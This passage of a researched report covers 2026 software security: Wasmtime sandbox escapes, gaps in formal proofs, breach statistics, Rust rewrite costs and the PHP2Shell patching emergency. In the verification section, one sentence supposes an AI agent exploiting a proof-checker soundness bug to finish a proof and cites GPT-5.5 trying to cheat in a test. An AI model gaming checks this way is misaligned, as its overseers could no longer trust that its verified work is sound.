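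In October 2026 they disclosed two flaws that could let a malicious module escape its sandbox, as reported in The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026). They rated each 9.9 out of 10 for severity. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115889* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, explains that Cranelift numbers the values in a module and packs these numbers into a limited space. In a very large function the numbers can overflow without warning, and Cranelift then mistakes one value for another. The second flaw affects only ARM64 processors. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115893* (2026), a jump with more than about 256,000 possible destinations can send the module to the wrong place in the machine code. On 4 December, OffSeq's *wasmtime · Cranelift* (2026) added another critical flaw, in which jump distances overflow at the ends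 of their range.

Rust prevents Wasmtime from misusing its own memory, but it doesn't check whether the machine code that Wasmtime produces is correct, because Rust handles that code as an ordinary list of bytes.

Docker's *CVE-2026-34971* describes an earlier flaw, from April. Cranelift's machine code is supposed to check each address before using it, but in this case it calculated the address twice and got different results. If a module may use addresses 0 to 999, for example, the code could check address 500 and then read address 5,000, which belongs to the host.

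The developers had found that flaw themselves, along with ten others, in a three-week search with AI tools. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the search found no new security flaws after the second week. But, as with curl, the search hadn't found every flaw. The ARM64 flaw disclosed in October was already there, and computers that had installed April's patches were still vulnerable to it.

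The other October flaw was already absent from the newest version of Wasmtime in April, but an older version that the developers still supported didn't get the fix until October, presumably because nobody had realised the bug was a security risk. During those six months, anyone who compared the two versions might have found the flaw. By 26 October the maintainers had reported no attacks using either flaw, and an attacker would first need a service that would compile their module.

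### Mistakes around a proof

Researchers had also formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions, yet April's ARM64 flaw was in those rules. The flaw was introduced in version 32 of Wasmtime, and nobody had updated the mathematical model to match the new code. Once the developers updated the model, the verification tool flagged the bug that the AI search had found. The proof had been sound, but only for the older code. The Bytecode Alliance therefore plans to rerun the verification whenever someone changes the rules.

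A proof can also be up to date but depend on faulty software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on the verified Lean version of zlib. A programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified and give up, then told it to look for vulnerabilities. Over about 19 hours and 105 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that Lean programs need to run.

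When a program asks for *n* bytes of memory, the runtime reserves *n* + 24, using the extra bytes for its own records. But the computer stores the total in 64 bits, so any total of 2⁶⁴ or more wraps round to a small number. For the largest possible request,

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps round to 23

A 156-byte ZIP file that listed an enormous size for its data could make the Lean 4 runtime reserve only 23 bytes. The program then wrote the contents of a file past the end of them. Every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026 had this flaw.

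Claude also found that a ZIP file with a false size could crash the program by making it request more memory than the computer had. The bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no specification or proof. Researchers who tested CompCert, the verified C compiler, in 2011 likewise found bugs in its unverified front end but none in the verified parts that optimise code.

The tools that check proofs can also have soundness bugs, which let them accept a false statement as proved. One researcher used a leading AI model to look for these bugs in five verification tools and found confirmed ones in Z3, Rocq, Kani and Verus, but none in ACL2. A soundness bug can make a verified program insecure only if the program's proof depends on the bug, and a human author is unlikely to write such a proof by accident. But an AI agent under pressure to finish a proof might find the bug and use it,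 much as GPT-5.5 tried to cheat in the *Vero* test. Independent proof checkers would catch most such cases, but they are easier to use with Lean, which produces a full proof to recheck, than with tools that accept Z3's answer without checking it.

A program can leak secrets through its timing even if it meets a specification that forbids secrets from affecting its steps. Modern processors save time by guessing which steps come next and starting on them early. In the Spectre attacks, revealed in 2018, an attacker makes the processor guess wrong and access secret data. The processor discards the results, but the data leaves traces that affect how quickly later steps run. A proof about the program's steps would not rule out this leak unless it included a model of the processor's guesses.

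### Weak cryptography in correct code

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even a program that implements the algorithms perfectly has them.

Correct code doesn't protect an encryption scheme if attackers can solve the mathematical problem it relies on. Suppose a toy scheme publishes the number 3,233 and is secure only while nobody can find the two primes that multiply to give it. Engineers could prove that their program multiplies 53 by 61 correctly and never reveals either number. An attacker could still divide 3,233 by one small prime after another until 53 works. Real schemes use numbers far too long for this, but a better mathematical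 method could still find their primes.

Nobody has proved that the cryptography in common use is hard to break. As the companies point out in their statement, people come to trust an algorithm because it survives repeated attempts to break it. Verified cryptographic code, such as Microsoft's SymCrypt or the code in the Signal project, therefore still depends on the assumption that its algorithms are hard to break, and AI is now testing that assumption much more intensively than before.

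The remedy is to replace the weak algorithms. The companies say their findings don't affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency, which rely on different mathematics. They have brought forward their own move to those standards, but see no immediate threat to the public. If any of the weak algorithms are used to keep messages secret, replacing them won't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

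### How breaches begin

Two large annual studies count the ways attackers get in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers breaches from October 2024 to November 2025, and its figures for how attackers first got in exclude breaches caused by employees' errors or misuse. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* covers the attacks that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, investigated in 2025. Its percentages include only cases where Mandiant could tell how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek gives Mandiant's separate figures for attacks on cloud services.

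| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Voice phishing, or pretexting for Verizon | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen or misused credentials | 13% | not given | 16% |
| Compromise of another company | counted separately | not given | 17% |
| Insiders | mostly excluded | not given | 14% |

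Phishing tricks someone with a false message or phone call, while pretexting first builds a relationship under a false story. TechTarget notes that Verizon separated pretexting from credential misuse this year, so the 13% figure isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

Exploits were the most common way in overall and were the first step in about a third of breaches. Patching, rewriting and verifying software could at best prevent that third. Moving to Rust alone would prevent far fewer. If memory errors make up a fifth to a third of the flaws that attackers use against ordinary companies, and attackers use every flaw equally often, Rust would prevent the first step in about 6 to 10% of breaches.

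The third isn't a strict limit, because some of the other categories include breaches that involved software flaws. Verizon found that 48% of breaches involved another company, and the problem at that company may have begun with an exploit. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common way in (30%) was an earlier break-in, often by a different group. These figures also predate Claude Mythos Preview, and the share of exploits has probably risen since. But AI can also help with deception, and attackers who find fewer usable flaws can spend more time tricking people over the phone.

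Attacks on cloud companies show that hardening software doesn't stop attackers from deceiving people. Two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, were behind much of the voice phishing that Mandiant saw at these companies. A caller who persuades a help desk to reset a password can get in even when the software works exactly as specified. In Verizon's data from practice attacks on employees, phone and text lures succeeded 40% more often than email.

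Stolen passwords also help later in an attack. Passwork, which sells a password manager, cites Verizon's finding that attackers misused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches. Many attackers then give themselves more power over a system, and 83% of these incidents involved no vulnerability, according to CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. Attackers could instead use misconfigurations, such as an ordinary account with an administrator's permissions. Mandiant has seen attackers use badly configured identity systems to issue themselves certificates and create administrator accounts that bypass extra login checks.

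Attackers can also tamper with software before it reaches its users. In 2024 someone who had spent years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library, hid a back door in its official releases. An engineer noticed it only because remote logins had become half a second slower. Rewriting the library in Rust wouldn't have helped, because the person making the changes was the attacker. A proof might have helped, but only if users had checked that it applied to the released program.

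### A secure core and isolation

Buterin proposes dealing with flaws that survive by making a small core of software extremely secure and isolating everything else. The rule of least privilege, which Mandiant also recommends, gives each program or person only the access they need. For instance, a program that displays pictures needs no access to passwords or the network. If an attacker takes control of it with a malicious picture, they still need another flaw to reach anything valuable. Unlike rewriting and verification, isolation also limits what a thief can do with a stolen password.

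How far removing some flaws disrupts attacks that chain several together depends on how many alternatives attackers have. Suppose an attack has *k* steps, each step offers *m* usable flaws, and any one of them will do. If defenders remove each flaw with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that the attacker can still complete the chain is

(1 − *r*ᵐ)ᵏ

If an attack takes three steps, each step has one usable flaw, and defenders remove half of all flaws, an attacker has only a 12.5% chance of still being able to complete it. With five flaws at each step, the chance is 91%, because at least one usually survives. Defenders would have to remove 90% of the flaws to bring it down to 7%. Removing a few flaws breaks the attacks that need them, but it may not stop attackers from building others. Isolation can help by reducing the number of flaws an attacker can reach at each step.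 A stolen password or a bad configuration can replace a flaw, so the real odds are worse for defenders than these figures.

Wasmtime is a hard test for this plan because it is itself the isolation layer. On a service that accepts customers' modules, an attacker's code is already running inside the sandbox and needs only one flaw to get out, so defenders have no chain of flaws to break. At least five critical flaws came to light in Wasmtime in 2026, even though the project already used Rust, constant fuzzing and a partial proof.

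A second barrier can still help, even if it was put there for another purpose. Julia's *Wasmtime*, an advisory for users of the Julia programming language, explains that April's ARM64 flaw didn't affect hosts that kept the default Spectre protections on. But OffSeq lists upgrading as the only remedy for the October flaw that affected all processors.

A service could also run Wasmtime inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to keep its contents away from the real one, so that an attacker would have to escape twice. But The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a flaw in Linux let a virtual machine read its host's memory in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud company. Researchers took full control of a host only in laboratory tests. Mandiant has also seen intruders use the software that manages virtual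 servers to copy the virtual disks of whole servers, which gave the intruders the stored passwords without logging in to the servers. That software belongs in the secure core too, and Mandiant advises keeping its accounts separate from the company's other accounts.

The core has to be small enough to verify and keep verified. A compiler that targets several kinds of processor is a poor candidate compared with the small seL4 kernel. Engineers could shrink Wasmtime's core by having a separate program check Cranelift's finished machine code and reject any memory access or jump that might leave the sandbox, as Google's Native Client did for programs in Chrome. They would then need to prove only the checker correct, because it would keep modules in the sandbox even if Cranelift made mistakes. The checker's rule is much easier to state than everything a compiler does, but optimised machine code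 can be hard to check, and an overly strict checker would reject harmless programs.

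## What would hardening cost, and who would pay?

Judging by Intel's and Bun's projects, AI can now write replacement code for 2 to 31 cents a line. Checking that code and getting people to use it costs considerably more. Technology companies pledged large sums for software security in 2026, mostly as credits for using their own AI models, but open-source projects need people more than they need AI.

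### The Great Refactor's budget

Bradley and Sastry would spend $98.15 million over five years to translate 100 million lines into Rust, or about 98 cents a line. They would employ 43 people, and they add 40% to salaries for benefits and taxes. Grouping their items by purpose gives this breakdown:

| What the money pays for | Five-year cost | Cents per line |
|---|---|---|
| AI services | $5.0m | 5 |
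| 15 Rust engineers who check the translations | $21.0m | 21 |
| Other engineers (AI, security, verification, infrastructure) | $34.9m | 35 |
| Helping maintainers and users to switch | $17.0m | 17 |
| Outside attack tests and rewards for finding bugs | $5.0m | 5 |
| Management and overheads | $15.3m | 15 |

Five cents a line for AI looks too low. At Bun's 31 cents, the AI would cost $31 million instead of $5 million. But AI prices are falling quickly, and the number of reviewers is a bigger problem:

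100,000,000 lines ÷ (15 engineers × 5 years × 220 working days) ≈ 6,060 lines per engineer per day

The Great Refactor's 15 engineers would each have to approve a line every five seconds for eight hours a day, or about 91,000 lines a day in total. Microsoft ran a ten-month trial of AI-written changes to .NET, its widely used programming platform. Its engineers accepted 535 of 878 changes, which added just over 95,000 lines. The Great Refactor would need to approve almost that many every day, though Microsoft's engineers weren't trying to accept as much code as possible.

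Bradley and Sastry expect automatic checks to handle most of the review, with experts as a final layer, so they may not intend anyone to read every line. If people did, at a brisk 1,200 lines a day each, the project would need 76 reviewers instead of 15, and the total would rise to about $184 million, or $210 million with AI at Bun's price. Even at $2 a line, conversion would be cheap compared with paying engineers to spend several person-years converting one moderately sized program.

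### Rebuilding the $2 billion saving

Bradley and Sastry estimate that the project would save $2 billion. They assume that an exploited flaw costs $4.8 million on average, that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that fixing a flaw costs $3,000, and that 70% of flaws are memory errors. They don't give the number of flaws, but it is possible to reconstruct it if the saving is

memory errors × (share exploited × $4.8 million + $3,000)

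If 0.5% of memory errors are exploited, each error costs $24,000 in expected damage and $3,000 to fix, or $27,000 in all. Avoiding those costs then saves $2 billion only if there are about 74,000 memory errors. If those are 70% of all flaws, the 100 million lines contain about 106,000 flaws, or roughly one per thousand lines.

That is close to the historical rate of memory errors in Android's C and C++ code. But the Android figure includes flaws that engineers have already fixed, and a rewrite saves money only on flaws that remain or that programmers would have added later. The last column of this table therefore assumes a tenth as many memory errors. The numbers in brackets are the savings as multiples of the $98 million budget.

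| Share of flaws exploited | Saving with 74,000 memory errors | Saving with 7,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $400m (4.1) | $40m (0.4) |
| 0.1% | $578m (5.9) | $58m (0.6) |
| 0.5% | $2.0bn (20) | $200m (2.0) |
| 1% | $3.8bn (38) | $378m (3.8) |

The 0.5% exploitation rate is reasonable as far as anyone can tell. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which is also about 0.5%, though two is too few to prove much. The figure of 74,000 memory errors is harder to believe, because it implies that attackers would exploit about 370 of them. MITRE's list of flaws exploited in one year, across all kinds of software, had 32 under the three main types of memory error, so 370 would be more than a decade's worth.

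In another way the estimate is too low, because it counts only one $4.8 million incident for each exploited flaw. Bradley and Sastry themselves put the cost of cleaning up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more. Preventing one flaw like that would save at least five times what the project costs. The project is probably worth its price, but mainly as insurance against a few disasters. The saving could be anywhere from well under $100 million to several billion, and it also depends on users switching to the Rust versions.

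### GitHub's rewrite

GitHub's Copilot runtime is the program that runs its AI coding agents. In 2026, Stephen Toub, a senior Microsoft engineer, led its conversion from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. The work took about 14.5 weeks. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's accounting, the AI use cost around $120,000 and the project took roughly three weeks of his own time. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

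The AI cost comes to 15 cents a line, three times the Great Refactor's allowance. This excludes the cost of colleagues' work reviewing the code and connecting the new program to other products. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, suspects that Bun's $165,000 also excludes a cost, that of the computers that constantly ran its tests.

GitHub replaced one component at a time while the product stayed in use, and released 135 versions during the migration. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before accepting. The average one would have contained over 6,000 lines, about what each Great Refactor engineer would have to check in a day. GitHub therefore relied on automated tests as well as review. Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime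 Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines.

The project is better evidence about cost than about security. TypeScript is already memory-safe, and GitHub mainly wanted speed and the ability to build the runtime into other programs. The change did remove the need for V8, the C++ engine that had run the runtime's TypeScript. But the engineers never had to work out which code owned each piece of memory, which is the hardest part of translating C.

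### What banks pay to replace old systems

Replacing a bank's main system costs far more than a price of $2 a line would lead one to expect. Reuters reported in 2017 that Commonwealth Bank of Australia had taken five years and spent more than A$1 billion, then about US$750 million, to replace its core banking platform. For comparison, translating Bank of New York Mellon's 343 million lines of COBOL would cost about $51 million at GitHub's price for AI. Even if AI wrote all the new code for free, a bank would still have to move its records, test the new system and keep payments running during the change.

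In April 2018, the British bank TSB botched the move of about five million customers from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform from Sabadell, its Spanish owner at the time. Up to 1.9 million people couldn't get into their accounts, and TSB took until December to return to normal. The failure cost £330 million in 2018, including about £125 million in compensation, £122 million for extra staff and advisers, and £49 million in fraud and other operational losses. Regulators later fined the bank a further £49 million. TSB was changing platforms rather than translating its old code, but a bank with a perfect translation of its COBOL would face the same danger on the day it switched over.

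AI makes it cheaper to test a new system against the old one, but Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents miss hidden behaviour in the old system. A 40-year-old payment system is likely to have much more hidden behaviour than a recent program like the Copilot runtime.

### Costs outside the budget

The Great Refactor's budget leaves out the costs to manufacturers that use a rewritten library. Suppose 2,000 products contain a library of 150,000 lines, about the size of libcurl. At $1 a line, the rewrite costs $150,000. If an engineer spends a week testing each product with the new version, the testing costs about $10.8 million at the Great Refactor's salaries, or 72 times as much as the rewrite. Manufacturers already do some of this testing whenever they update a library, so the extra cost is lower for products they update often. A Rust version that works exactly like the C one also needs less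 testing than one that requires programmers to change their own code.

Some products need more than testing after a change. The maker of a medical device or an aircraft may have to show regulators again that the software is safe, even when only one library has changed. Such companies have a strong reason to avoid changing code that works.

The budget includes $10 million in grants to retrain maintainers and five staff to help people switch languages. Bradley and Sastry quote an outsourcing company's claim that C programmers outnumber Rust programmers by a thousand to one. That ratio is probably exaggerated, but a volunteer who has maintained a C library for 20 years may not want to learn a new language to keep doing it.

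### Why shared libraries get too little money

The costs of hardening a library fall mostly on its maintainers, while the benefits go to its users. Rewriting the 150,000-line library from the earlier example would cost $150,000. On the Great Refactor's assumptions, each memory error costs society $27,000, so the rewrite pays for itself if it prevents six. But the maintainers save only the $3,000 they would have spent on each fix, so they break even only if it prevents 50.

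The users could pay instead, but each has little reason to. If the $24,000 in expected damage from each flaw is spread over 1,000 companies, fixing a flaw saves each company $24. Any company that did pay would also protect its competitors for free. OpenSSL, for example, had only five core developers when Heartbleed became public.

AI has made the imbalance worse by multiplying the reports that maintainers have to check. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL's security inbox rose from about nine reports and enquiries a month to about 70. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. Money alone doesn't solve the problem. Quincy Castro of the software company Chainguard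 told Poireault that banks had used leading AI models to find flaws but weren't equipped to fix them.

Bradley and Sastry want the US government to provide $50 to 75 million of the Great Refactor's budget, and technology companies to provide 30 to 40%. They also want government buyers to favour memory-safe software, to give manufacturers an incentive to switch. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has begun to create a similar incentive through law.

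### Who has pledged what

In March 2026, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026). This is the money that maintainers can most easily use. OpenSSF manages it with Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, contributed $2.5 million and says the money is meant to help maintainers fix flaws faster.

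Most of the other pledges consist of AI use or technical help:

| Pledge | Amount | What it consists of | Finding or fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven companies, March | $12.5m | Grants | Mostly fixing |
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | $100m | AI credits for participants | Both |
| Anthropic, open-source donations | $4m | Cash | Not specified |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | $35m | AI credits | Mostly fixing |
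| OpenAI, open-source support | $17m | AI credits and direct support | Both |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1bn | Subsidised AI access, training and support | Both |
| IBM and Red Hat, Lightwell | $5bn | Commercial investment | Mostly fixing |
| US government, Gold Eagle | No new money | Existing staff and budgets | Both |
| ARIA | £20m | Research grants | Verification |

Some of these amounts may overlap. According to Notebookcheck, $2.5 million of Anthropic's $4 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. That may be Anthropic's share of the March grants. The $17 million that OpenAI lists for open source may include the $10 million in credits it had offered to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws.

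Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company's $35 million is for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways others can copy, and making projects resistant to whole classes of attack. The last of these could include rewriting code. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that the fund's credits help only projects that already have people to use them.

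The $1 billion from OpenAI is also in credits, access and training rather than cash, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. It is meant for organisations with limited security staff, including water and electricity companies, local governments and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) sets a target of using it all within six months of September. That much would pay for the AI in more than 8,000 rewrites like GitHub's. These organisations may struggle to use it that quickly, which is presumably why the programme includes training and hands-on help.

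Red Hat sells support for open-source software, and Lightwell, its project with IBM, is for business customers whose versions of open-source packages are at risk. Maintainers may also benefit if Red Hat shares its fixes. The White House set up Gold Eagle in July to collect reports of flaws and coordinate patches, using existing government resources. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, the think tank CSIS has urged Congress to provide new money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

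With its free OSS Scanner, Anthropic mainly pays for finding flaws, since the scanner sends unreviewed AI reports to projects that sign up (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). When it announced the scanner, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough, although finding flaws was easier than ever. It also promised on-site engineers, who can do work that credits can't, to help protect operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines).

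In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft tried to take over some of the maintainers' checking. They reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). That moves much of the work from volunteers to two companies that can afford to pay people to do it.

### The pledges against the need

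The March grants and Anthropic's donations come to at most $16.5 million. At the Great Refactor's salaries, this would pay for about 59 years of one engineer's work, enough to review about 16 million lines at 1,200 lines a day. Anthropic's $35 million in credits would translate about 230 million lines at GitHub's price. The pledges could therefore pay to translate about 15 times as much code as they could pay engineers to review.

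Patching what is already known would be cheaper. By November, maintainers had 4,458 reports from Anthropic that had no known patch. At $3,000 each, fixing them would cost about $13 million, which the grants and donations could just cover. If all 37,966 of Anthropic's candidates were real, fixing them would cost $114 million. But the grants have other uses, and money can't quickly produce more people who know a particular library well enough to repair it.

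At $1 to $2 a line, rewriting the roughly 15 billion lines of C and C++ estimated earlier would cost $15 to $30 billion, not counting testing by users. Most of that code belongs to companies, which would have to pay for the rewriting themselves. They have more reason to pay than the users of a shared library do, because the company that pays for the work also gets the benefit. But a company that loses little when its customers are hacked will spend too little on security.

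### When not to rewrite

Rewriting is a poor choice for a system that its owner will soon replace. Suppose a program of 150,000 lines has two memory errors a year, each costing $27,000. A $150,000 rewrite would save $54,000 a year and take almost three years to pay for itself. If the owner plans to replace the program in two years, patching it until then is cheaper.

Isolating a program can remain better value than rewriting it for many years. Suppose the owner could spend $20,000 to put the same program behind a barrier that prevents 90% of the expected damage but none of the repair costs. That would save $43,200 a year. The rewrite would save more each year but cost $130,000 more at the start, so it would take about 12 years to make up the difference. A barrier also suits factory equipment whose owner doesn't have the source code or can't stop the machines long enough to replace their software.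 For a shared library, though, a single rewrite can protect everyone who installs it, while each user would have to build and maintain a separate barrier.

Retiring code costs least when nobody needs it. In 2014, operators who couldn't upgrade OpenSSL immediately could rebuild it without the feature that contained the Heartbleed bug, which most websites didn't need.

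## Do operators install fixes as fast as attackers exploit flaws?

Operators usually install fixes more slowly than attackers exploit flaws. In 2025, organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, and the median fix took 43 days. In 2026, mass attacks on a new WordPress flaw began less than two days after the patch came out. Software that updates itself can be patched that quickly, but hospitals, water companies and owners of old devices usually can't keep up.

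### Exploitation and installation times

Google's threat researchers measure the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security. A negative number means the first attack came before the patch. These figures come from a report that draws on Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks, and Mandiant's clients probably face more zero-days than an ordinary company.

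Even with an average of −7 days, most attacks can come after the patch. For example, the average is about −7 days if attackers use one flaw 90 days before its patch and nine others two days after theirs. VulnCheck found evidence of first attacks on 884 flaws in 2025, and about 29% of those attacks came on or before the day the CVE entry appeared. Installing patches quickly could therefore help with most exploited flaws.

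Verizon's 2026 report has the best figures on installation. They rest on more than a billion anonymised repair records from Qualys, which sells vulnerability scanning (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*). According to a passage quoted by Eclypsium, a firmware security company, the share of catalogued flaws that organisations fully fixed fell from 38% to 26% in a year, and the median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43.

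The 43-day median can't cover all the flaws, because organisations never finished fixing most of them. If it covers just the 26% they did finish, they had fully fixed only about 13% of all the flaws after 43 days. But a company that has updated 990 of its 1,000 computers presumably still counts as unfinished.

Companies weren't necessarily working more slowly, since they had 50% more of these flaws to deal with, according to CPO Magazine. For every 100 flaws in the earlier year, they fixed 38. In 2025 there were 150, and they fixed 26%, or 39. The data end in autumn 2025, so they don't include the many flaws AI discovered in 2026.

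Qualys's customers pay it to look for unpatched software, so they probably install fixes faster than most organisations. Bitsight, which scans organisations' systems from the internet, reported in 2024 that the median time to fix a flaw in CISA's catalogue was 174 days across more than a million organisations.

A simple model gives a sense of how much faster installation would have to be. If every unpatched computer has the same chance of getting the patch each day, and half have it after *m* days, then

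share still vulnerable after *t* days = ½^(*t*/*m*)

| Median installation time | Vulnerable after 2 days | Vulnerable after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 97% | 38% |
| 21 days | 94% | 14% |
| 7 days | 82% | 0.3% |
| 1 day | 25% | almost none |

Halving the installation time protects almost no additional computers from an attack that arrives after two days, but it protects many from later attacks. The model overestimates how many computers get patched because it assumes that everyone eventually installs the patch.

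### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two memory errors, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. In the first, a request that hit PHP's per-request memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-prepared data that PHP later treated as valid. In the second, a use-after-free error, a crash could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request.

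A PHP developer had seen the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, while fixing an outside audit's finding. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The security team made decisions by consensus and repeatedly failed to reach it. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) calls the delay "a structural failure" and also attributes it to a lack of people.

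AI-assisted audits made the problem urgent. The security company Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of Patch the Planet, and on 11 August it reported a way to take control of a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying cause that day, and the company Wiz reported another way to attack it on 24 August. Because three groups had found ways to exploit the flaw within two weeks, the maintainers had to assume that attackers could too.

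The fix came out ten weeks after Calif's report. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers gave it early to the biggest web hosts and planned a public release for 22 October. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the CVE numbers of the two flaws began circulating online. The team moved the release forward to 13:40 UTC the next day, less than 23 hours after the leak. EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) adds that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared the installable packages.

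CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, had advised organisations that couldn't patch in time to take their sites offline. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists many that did. France took down the websites of local prefectures, and Finland shut the government's public web services. Denmark's national school communication platform went offline. Dutch organisations that took sites offline included many hospitals, the Port of Rotterdam and the five largest political parties. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took down some of its systems until it could patch them. Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services.

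*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch. Whittaker infers that some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and millions by the following day.

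Yet the attackers seem to have achieved very little. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, said that the flaws were harder to exploit than the agency had expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation on 26 October. A laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, 171 of which were sending actual attack code. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on a decoy server set up to make the attack easy. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. Tom's Hardware ran a headline on 4 November saying that the exploit "ravages servers" (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability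 post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*), but none of the other accounts supports this.

Experts could exploit the flaws reliably. The head of Trail of Bits said his company had an unpublished exploit that worked on ordinary servers with their usual protections on and gave an attacker complete control of the machine. But the security analyst Adrian Sanabria said the exploits that anyone could download didn't work.

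How quickly servers got the patch is hard to measure. Whittaker wrote on 30 October that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* tracks patching by the version number each server reports, but these numbers can mislead. sonic0002 (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that a fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, still reports the old PHP version 8.3.6 because Ubuntu adds security fixes without changing the number. Servers running PHP 8.1 or older had no official patch to install because the PHP project no longer supports those versions. Censys' earlier, undated survey, *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, found outdated PHP on more than 70% of the WordPress sites it could see.

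Operators who patched promptly in October soon had to patch again. On 19 November PHP released fixes for seven more critical flaws, and one of these fixes was needed because the October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). A fix for another flaw was due the same day, almost four weeks after it became public. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another way to carry out a similar attack.

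Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of known breaches doesn't prove that it was, because early patches at the big hosts, firewall rules and shutdowns may have prevented some. Caspers's comment suggests that the difficulty of the exploit mattered at least as much as these measures. But nobody could have relied on that difficulty on 21 October, and going offline for a few hours as a precaution was a minor inconvenience for most websites, though probably not for a bank or a hospital.

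### Two attacks that succeeded or spread faster

Earlier in 2026, attackers did far more damage through a flaw in cPanel, a program that hosting companies use to manage websites. They had been exploiting it for about 64 days before the patch came out on 28 April. Daily Security Review's *One Zero-Day, 40,000 Servers* reports that about 40,000 servers were compromised. Once details of the exploit were public, attacks rose a hundredfold in 24 hours. Censys found signs of ransomware on 7,135 servers, according to webhosting.today's *the cpanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026).

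The cPanel flaw let an attacker gain administrator access by altering the file that records who is logged in. This attack works in much the same way on every server, whereas an exploit for PHP's memory errors must account for differences in how each server arranges its memory.

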